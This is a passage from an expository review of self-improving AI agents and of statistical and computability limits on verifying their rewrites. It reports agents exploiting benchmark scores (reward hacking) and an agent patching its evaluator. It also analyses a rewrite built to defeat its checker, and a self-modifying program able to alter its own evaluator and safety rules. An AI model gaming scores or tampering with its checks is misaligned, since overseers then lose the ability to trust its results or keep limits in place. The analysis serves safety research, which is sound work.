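Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a stricter acceptance rule. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine learning research, such as training models and improving algorithms, and keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than every earlier one. The agent has access to public scores while it works, but AIDE² grades it on private data. In eight days AIDE² considered 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search.

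Another test measured how often agents improved a visible score without serving its purpose. The agents wrote small programs for graphics processors, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the apparent speed-up held up in real training runs. In a sample of only 38 cases, the number in which the agent had merely exploited the score fell from 21 to 12 (from 55 to 32 percent), although the system had never selected for this.

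Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent is also better at producing further improvements, a crucial question for self-improvement. An improved agent proposed the rewrites in three new runs, and the human-designed agent proposed them in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. It provides no evidence that the improvements compound.

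### What these systems cannot rewrite

A Gödel machine can change all of its software, including the rule for accepting changes. The test-based systems can change much less:

| System | How it chooses | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A working child joins the archive; higher scores bring more children | The scaffold's tools, instructions and workflow | Language model, benchmark, archive rules and choice of parents |
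| Huxley-Gödel Machine | It extends agents whose clades pass many tests | The scaffold | Language model, benchmark and search rules |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | As above, with more evidence for each rewrite | The scaffold | Language model, benchmark and search rules |
| AIDE² | It keeps a rewrite only if the private grade beats all earlier ones | The research agent's search method, memory and instructions | Language models, proposing agent, tasks and acceptance rule |

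Wang and colleagues describe the language model's weights as fixed hardware. The fixed part of Schmidhuber's design was a simple function that performs one elementary operation at a time, whereas here it is a trained model that produces all the rewrites and supplies most of the agent's ability. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite the programs for training their models, but they left this out because of the computation it would require.

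In the main AIDE² run, the human-designed agent proposed every rewrite, so the improved agents did not write their own successors. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines are closer to the original idea because each agent edits its own code, and an agent that gets better at editing can produce better rewrites.

Some systems can change more. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent (unrelated to the agents of Zimmermann and colleagues) replaces parts of its program while running. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists Gödel Agent and another system, Hyperagents, among those that can also edit the procedure for making modifications. But such a system still needs a standard for telling good modifications from bad ones.

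An agent that rewrites itself may be able to influence how even a fixed evaluator grades it. In AIDE², the private scoring program for one task crashed on all of its test cases if any one of them failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch repaired a real fault, but a less helpful one might have raised the grade without improving the agent.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

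Choosing the rewrite with the highest of many test scores favours rewrites that scored well by luck. Suppose that 99 rewrites have no effect on performance, and that random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will then be about 0.05 too high on average. Srikanth and colleagues warn that accepting one such rewrite by mistake can derail the search, because all later rewrites build on it.

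Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk. Their machine may adopt a rewrite only with a statistical certificate that the rewrite is better than the current version, and the whole run has a fixed error budget. The method controls which rewrites the machine adopts but does not find them, and it works with any source of proposals.

Let U(s) be the expected score of version s on tasks drawn at random from a specified distribution. Adopting version c in place of s is a false acceptance if U(c) ≤ U(s), so a rewrite that changes nothing counts as an error too. For its k-th attempt at a certificate, the machine sets an error level αₖ before it sees the new test results. If the rewrite is no improvement, the test may accept it with a probability of at most αₖ. All the levels together must not exceed the budget δ:

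α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The probability of at least one false acceptance in the whole run is then at most δ, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. This holds even if later proposals depend on earlier results. If the machine also keeps the same U throughout, every rewrite it adopts is an improvement with probability at least 1 − δ.

One possible choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With a budget of 5 percent, the first three attempts get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent, and the infinite series of levels sums to exactly 5 percent. Without a shared budget, a machine that tested 40 useless rewrites at 5 percent each could adopt at least one of them with a probability of 87 percent. Failed attempts also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

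### How a rewrite earns its certificate

A rewrite may have been selected partly by luck, so the test results used to select it cannot also certify it. The machine therefore freezes the rewrite, then draws new tasks and compares it with the current version on them.

One kind of certificate works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the candidate each time. If X is the candidate's score minus the current version's score on a task, and λ is the share of the money at stake, each task multiplies the money by

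1 + λ · X

If the candidate is no better, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. The machine can therefore check the result after every task and adopt the rewrite as soon as the gambler's money reaches 1/α units.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a task scores 1 if solved and 0 if not. A task that only the candidate solves multiplies the money by 1.5, one that only the current version solves halves it, and all others leave it unchanged. On the first attempt, α is 0.025 and the gambler needs 40 units. That takes ten wins without a loss, since nine give 38.4 units and ten give 57.7. On the tenth attempt, the gambler needs 2,200 units, which takes 19 wins without a loss.

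Small improvements require a great deal of evidence. For a simpler certificate with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a number that is sure to be enough:

n > (2/μ²) · (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement and β the acceptable probability of missing it. With α = 0.025 and β = 0.1, detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points takes about 2,400 tasks, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 240,000. Other tests need fewer, but 60 tasks are rarely enough. A candidate that solves six more of them than its parent would pass an exact test at the 2.5 percent level only if it also solved every task the parent solved. If it solved seven tasks that the parent failed but failed one that the parent solved, it would not pass, because a result at least that good would happen by chance 3.5 percent of the time.

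The machine must not be able to change the evaluator, the access to test data, the certificate program or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues call these the protected verification layer. Anyone who wants to change it needs a separate argument that the guarantee still holds. A Statistical Gödel Machine therefore cannot rewrite its own acceptance rule, but it also never has to prove that a new rule is reliable, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

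### What the certificates achieved

In a revised version of their paper from 2026, Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a small numerical problem where they knew the exact value of every possible change. A program had to calculate the areas under 36 curves, and each rewrite changed the number of intervals it divided them into. They ran the process 2,000 times with 40 rounds each. When the program adopted every change that looked good in eight quick tests, 76.5 percent of the runs included a false acceptance. With certificates and an error budget, none did, and the average share of curves calculated accurately rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent. This took almost nine times as many tests.

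An ordinary 5 percent test for each rewrite, without a common budget, did just as well and used somewhat fewer resources. When Wu and colleagues required the program to be more accurate, even the quick tests led to no false acceptances, and the certificates only used more resources. The example shows the value of fresh evidence but not an advantage of the common budget.

In simulations with artificial improvements and random noise, 0.15 to 0.20 percent of runs included a false acceptance with the budget, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 percent with separate tests. But nearly all the errors the budget prevented were changes with no effect, and its stricter levels also blocked useful changes. In one setting, the machine adopted an average of 5.03 good rewrites per run instead of 5.36 and used more tests. Final performance was lower with the budget in all four settings. A weak but real improvement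 had a 29 percent chance of being accepted at an error level of 5 percent, but a chance of under 5 percent at the level of the tenth attempt.

The last experiment used a real learning system, a network that sorts images into 100 categories. The possible changes were new learning rates, which determine how strongly the network adjusts to each batch of examples. In 25,000 random draws, the first candidate was right and the current network wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times. The machine adopted the candidate, and accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The second candidate, trained from the new network, had scored 0.4 points higher than that network during development. On fresh draws, it was right and the new network wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, so the machine rejected it.

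This single run with two attempts shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but it cannot show how often errors occur over a long run. An ordinary test would have made the same two decisions. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results, including those for a standard image benchmark and a simulated moon landing, as certified improvements, because the published error bounds do not support that claim.

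The statistical methods are older. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon, who in 2021 studied rules for approving changes to medical prediction programs. One danger is that each new version can be slightly worse than the last, within the permitted margin, until the program is much worse than the original. Requiring every rewrite to be strictly better avoids this.

### Proof, certificate and benchmark score

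The three acceptance rules differ first in what they compare. Schmidhuber's target theorem compares two whole futures, including all later rewrites. Certificates and benchmarks compare the present scores of two versions, but benchmarks usually have fewer tasks and no limit on the probability of error. A rewrite that helps the agent solve more tasks can therefore earn a certificate even if it makes the agent worse at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to measure this longer-term effect, but without an error bound.

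The longer-term effect could in principle be certified as well. Each observation would compare the final scores of two complete searches, one started with the rewrite and one without it. By the formula above, certifying a difference of 10 percentage points would need about 2,400 such pairs. At 517 processor hours per Huxley-Gödel run, a single rewrite would require about 2.5 million processor hours.

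The rules also fail in different ways. If a Gödel machine has true axioms and a sound formal system, its theorem is certain, but one false axiom can justify any number of bad rewrites. A certificate requires no theory of why a rewrite helps, only tasks drawn at random from the right distribution, and it no longer applies if users bring different tasks. A benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's own tasks, and how far it carries over to others is a matter of judgement. Tests on separate tasks, such as those by Darzi and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues, give that judgement some support.

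Certificates and scores are also based on averages. A new driving program could reach the depot faster on 999 trips out of 1,000 and drive off the cliff on the other one. If the score counts only the average time saved, the program may well be certified. A Gödel machine whose utility function scores the worst case would reject it, but no number of successful test drives can completely rule out a rare disaster.

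Proofs and tests can be combined. A certificate provides no assurance if a rewrite can alter the evaluator or the record of the error budget. An AI prover could try to determine in Lean whether a piece of code can reach them, using only axioms about the computer, because this is a question about programs. The tests would then only have to establish whether the rewrite is useful.

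## Limits on what any check of a rewrite can guarantee

One program can judge another by proofs, certificates or benchmark scores, but in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on all such judgements. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

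Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how it is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that anyone can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states. But no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it will drive the robot to a depot. For any program h, we can write a new program that first runs h, ignores the result, and then drives the way a known good driver does. The robot reaches the depot if h finishes and never moves if h runs forever. A perfect checker of driving programs could therefore tell whether any given h finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs.

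### A rewrite that defeats its checker

*The Self-Improvement Problem* applies the same idea directly to rewrites. A program scores 1 if, on input 0, it halts and prints 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The checker V reads the current agent p and a candidate q, and always answers "accept" or "reject". It is reliable if everything it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

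Let p be a program that prints 0, and let q do the following:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, print 0.
3. If V rejects q, print 1.

By Kleene's theorem, q can contain the description of itself that it needs in step 1. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has missed an improvement. So no checker that always answers can be both reliable and complete.

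For a fixed p, this nearly restates Rice's theorem, as the paper acknowledges. But the proof also constructs a candidate that defeats the checker by predicting its verdict. A coding agent that has learned what its automated reviewer checks for is in a similar position.

### How far a finite life helps

Schmidhuber's rule that a Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove is a good reply to the objection from Rice's theorem, because the machine doesn't have to judge every candidate rewrite. It can skip a rewrite and keep looking, but it then misses any improvement that rewrite would have made.

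His other reply, that the machine meets only a limited number of events, means that one could in principle check every possible input history. But this is impractical, because a robot that receives one bit per second has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible histories after five minutes.

Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point about fixed finite systems in general. Exhaustive search can settle whether such a system has a property, but the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. However, a particular rewrite may still be easy to judge.

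A guarantee for finite systems of every size is harder still. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. A search will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but no general method can confirm that there is none. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every size, because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. That is right if its hardware can grow without limit. But a robot with a fixed lifespan can build only a limited amount of hardware, so its designer could set a maximum size in advance. Schmidhuber's reply therefore deals with the undecidability, but not with the amount of computation a check requires.

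### Guarantees with and without a time limit

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that even without requiring a complete checker, no searcher can return some improvement whenever a proposal generator offers one, even if it can read the generator's code. For any searcher, the proof constructs a generator whose first proposal is a program that runs the searcher, prints 0 if the searcher chose that program, and prints 1 if not. All the other proposals are copies of the current agent. The first proposal is an improvement only if the searcher doesn't choose it, so the searcher either picks a bad proposal or misses the only improvement.

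Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a checker flips coins and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every candidate. If it uses ten flips, an ordinary program can run it on all 1,024 possible sequences and take the majority verdict, which is always correct. But no ordinary program can always be correct, so no such checker can exist. Hiding the checker's code may stop a proposer from constructing the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

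The paper exempts human checks, arguing that a person is not a computable procedure. That exemption holds only if no program could reproduce the person's verdicts.

The guarantees return if the score counts only what a program prints within T steps and the searcher considers at most B proposals, each of which the generator must produce within a fixed time. The searcher can then run every candidate and return the first one that scores higher than the current agent, so it is reliable and never misses an improvement among those proposals. The trick that defeated the unlimited searcher no longer works. If T = 1,000 and the searcher needs more than 1,000 steps, a candidate that starts by running the searcher cannot finish in time and scores 0. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as the searcher can calculate them.

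This also works for an agent that interacts with a world if the horizon, actions and observations are finite, the agent has a limited number of steps for each move, and the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The calculation can still be enormous, because ten possible observations per move over 20 moves give up to 10²⁰ histories.

The searcher guarantees an improvement in the time-limited score, but that score can rise while real performance falls. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its score is 0. Each rewrite makes one solution fast enough to count but leaves the agent unable to solve another task. After five rewrites, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the agent can solve only five of the ten tasks. This can happen without any attempt to deceive the checker. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would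 reveal the loss.

A checker that accepts only rewrites with a valid proof stays reliable without any time limit on the programs it judges, if its formal system is sound. However, it misses infinitely many improvements. Knowing that q is better than p requires knowing that p will never print 1, and if p runs forever, no finite run will show this. Therefore, no program can list all true improvements. A program can list everything the checker accepts, so if the checker missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add them by hand and complete the list, which is impossible.

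### Whether a property survives the next rewrite

An agent that is safe now may not be safe after it rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by an update rule Φ, a program that turns every program x into its next version, Φ(x). The theorem about a property P, such as safety, makes these assumptions:

- P depends only on what a program computes, and a program that never produces any output lacks P.
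- If two programs compute the same thing, so do their next versions.
- Φ ruins at least one program that has P, and does not give P to the program without output.

No algorithm can then decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) agree about P. By the assumption about programs that compute the same thing, whether the update leaves P unchanged depends only on what x computes. The update leaves P unchanged for the program without output but not for the ruined program, so Rice's theorem applies.

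Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example the safety property P is "finishes on every input", and the update produces a program that finishes on no input except possibly 0. If the present version has P, the next one does not, so a checker that always answers "no" is right in every such case. The undecidability in the theorem comes from programs whose present status is unknown. The conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose P means "prints 0 on input 0", and the next version prints 0 on that input only after running the old version on input 1. The next version then has P only if that run finishes, and knowing that the old version has P does not help determine whether it will.

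The assumption about programs that compute the same thing also excludes most Gödel machines. Two versions of the robot's software may produce the same outputs until the one with the faster proof searcher finds a rewrite that the other would have found much later or not at all.

Designers can also choose an update rule that cannot ruin P. If every steering command must pass through a fixed routine that brakes at the edge of the cliff, the rest of the software can keep changing indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita fairly says that such shields sacrifice generality, but they sacrifice much less of it than giving up self-modification would.

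### Limited risk and unlimited improvement

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) allows a checker to make mistakes. At step n, it accepts an unsafe rewrite with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability tₙ. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all tₙ to be infinite, so that the agent never stops improving.

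Suppose the checker sorts rewrites by features that safe and unsafe ones can share. If δₙ falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p > 1, Scrivens proves that the sum of tₙ is finite. The reason is the inequality

tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C and β are constants, β is less than 1, and pβ is greater than 1. For example, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = 0.75, tₙ is at most C/n^1.5. Even an endless supply of safe proposals would then lead to no more than about 2.6 · C acceptances on average. The theorem doesn't cover some schedules on which the risk falls more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n).

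Scrivens also reports that over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, a checker of this kind can accept at most about 87 safe rewrites, compared with some 500,000 for a verifier that proves half of them safe. The figure of 87 depends on how well the features separate safe from unsafe rewrites. It assumes two normal distributions one standard deviation apart; at four, the same formula gives about 226,000.

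The impossibility theorem also requires the evidence about each rewrite to stay equally informative. A Statistical Gödel Machine can avoid this condition by drawing more test tasks for later attempts. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the amount of checking, and this machine does more checking. The number of tasks needed to confirm an improvement of a given size grows slowly, only about as fast as the logarithm of 1/δₙ, so the machine can meet both of Scrivens's conditions if worthwhile improvements don't become ever smaller. This works for average scores, but if "unsafe" means driving off the cliff once in a billion trips, the number of tests becomes impractical.

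Scrivens's own solution is a verifier that never accepts an unsafe rewrite. It starts from software with a known safety margin and accepts only changes too small to use up that margin. If a robot stays at least 2 metres from a cliff, and changing its parameters by one unit can shift its path by at most 4 metres, any change of less than half a unit is safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the verifier accepted 35.2 percent of the safe changes. But the bound on the effect of a change was an estimate, so the verifier is guaranteed to reject every unsafe change only if that estimate is correct.

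### What self-rewriting can add

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers whether an agent can rewrite itself into one that solves problems it could never have solved before. The problems have yes-or-no answers, and the agent may consult a resource A, such as a database. C(A) is the set of all problems that some program with access to A can decide, however long it takes.

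By Lu's theorem, an agent whose every rewrite is itself a computation using A can never decide a problem outside C(A), even if it rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting. A single fixed program can simulate the agent's entire history, rewrites included, and give the same answers. Self-modification therefore cannot let such an agent decide, for every program that uses A, whether that program halts.

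Only an outside source whose answers are not computable from A can add such problems. A fixed file of training data adds none, because the original program could have included it.

An agent can still improve a great deal without leaving C(A), for example by storing the answers to more and more questions so that it can answer them quickly. Since a Gödel machine's utility function rewards speed, the machine may gain greatly from rewrites that don't expand the set of problems it could solve in unlimited time.

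Lu also studies when an agent can stop asking a teacher. Suppose the robot should brake when an odd number of certain sensors are on, but doesn't know which of its three sensors count. It asks whether to brake when only sensors 1 and 2 are on, then only 1 and 3, then only 2 and 3, and the teacher answers no, yes, yes. Those answers fit both a rule that counts sensors 1 and 2 and a rule that counts only sensor 3. The third question was unnecessary, because its answer followed from the first two. If the robot had instead asked about sensor 1 alone, it would have known the rule for certain.

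This certainty depends on knowing what form the rule takes. For arbitrary programs, Lu proves that no algorithm can always supply a finite set of tests sufficient to tell two of them apart. Suppose one program always prints 0, and the other prints 1 on input t if a program h has halted within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If h ever halts, a sufficient set of tests must include an input where the two differ. Running the tests would therefore reveal whether h halts, which no algorithm can determine for every h. So a machine replacing a component with a faster one can't rely on a general method for deciding how many tests are enough. It needs a proof that uses specific properties of the two components.

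### The claimed equivalence for language models

In their paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own operation well enough. They call this the introspection threshold. They also prove that a self-simulating loop can make the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. Together, the conjecture and the proof might suggest that a language model above the threshold would have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

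The proof doesn't support this. It starts with a program that simulates itself, evaluates the result and modifies its code. Zhang and colleagues then replace the evaluator with the Gödel machine's proof check and the modifier with its proof searcher, which makes the acceptance conditions, in their words, "definitionally equal". The proof also assumes an exact simulation of the hardware, a utility function written as a formula, and consistent axioms. A language model that judges its own rewrites by impression satisfies none of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't show that current models have complete introspection, and the threshold remains a conjecture.

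They also prove that a self-simulating program can turn itself into any other program. They infer that no safety rule written into such a program is guaranteed to survive, and that hard limits must lie outside the code it can change. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it shows only what the program can write, not what a program with a strict evaluator would do. The advice to put hard limits outside that code is still sound, because the program can also change its evaluator.

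### Unprovable, too costly and undecidable

Some real improvements cannot be proved in the agent's formal system. Suppose the robot's software includes an alarm that stops the motor if the proof searcher derives a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the alarm only wastes computing time, and deleting it would be an improvement. But a machine that searches forever would have to prove its own consistency to show that the alarm will never go off, and Gödel's second theorem rules this out. Adding a stronger axiom could make the proof possible, but other improvements would still be unprovable.

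Other improvements have proofs that are too long to find in time. In a predictable world with a fixed last step, there is a step-by-step proof that deleting the alarm is an improvement, but the robot would run out of time before finishing it. A finite lifetime makes some unprovable improvements provable in principle, but their proofs take too long to find. A faster computer or a better prover may help in those cases.

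For a second example using the candidate q, let V accept a rewrite only if a sound system has a proof of at most a million symbols that the rewrite is better. If V accepted q, the system would have proved something false, so V rejects q, and q is a real improvement. The system can prove that q is better by following V's calculation to the end, but any such proof is longer than a million symbols.

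Undecidability limits methods that must work for every program. No single rewrite is undecidable in this sense, because a program that always accepts or one that always rejects will give the right answer for it, even if nobody knows which. When Schmidhuber writes that his machine ignores improvements "whose utility is undecidable", he must mean that their utility can be neither proved nor disproved in its formal system. More computing power does not remove undecidability, but a designer can avoid it by restricting the programs, limiting their running time, or letting the checker leave some cases open.

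If no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement, every sound proof system must leave some candidates unsettled. Otherwise, a search through all the system's proofs would decide the question for every candidate. But this is no reason to expect that a particular rewrite, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine, will be among the unsettled ones.
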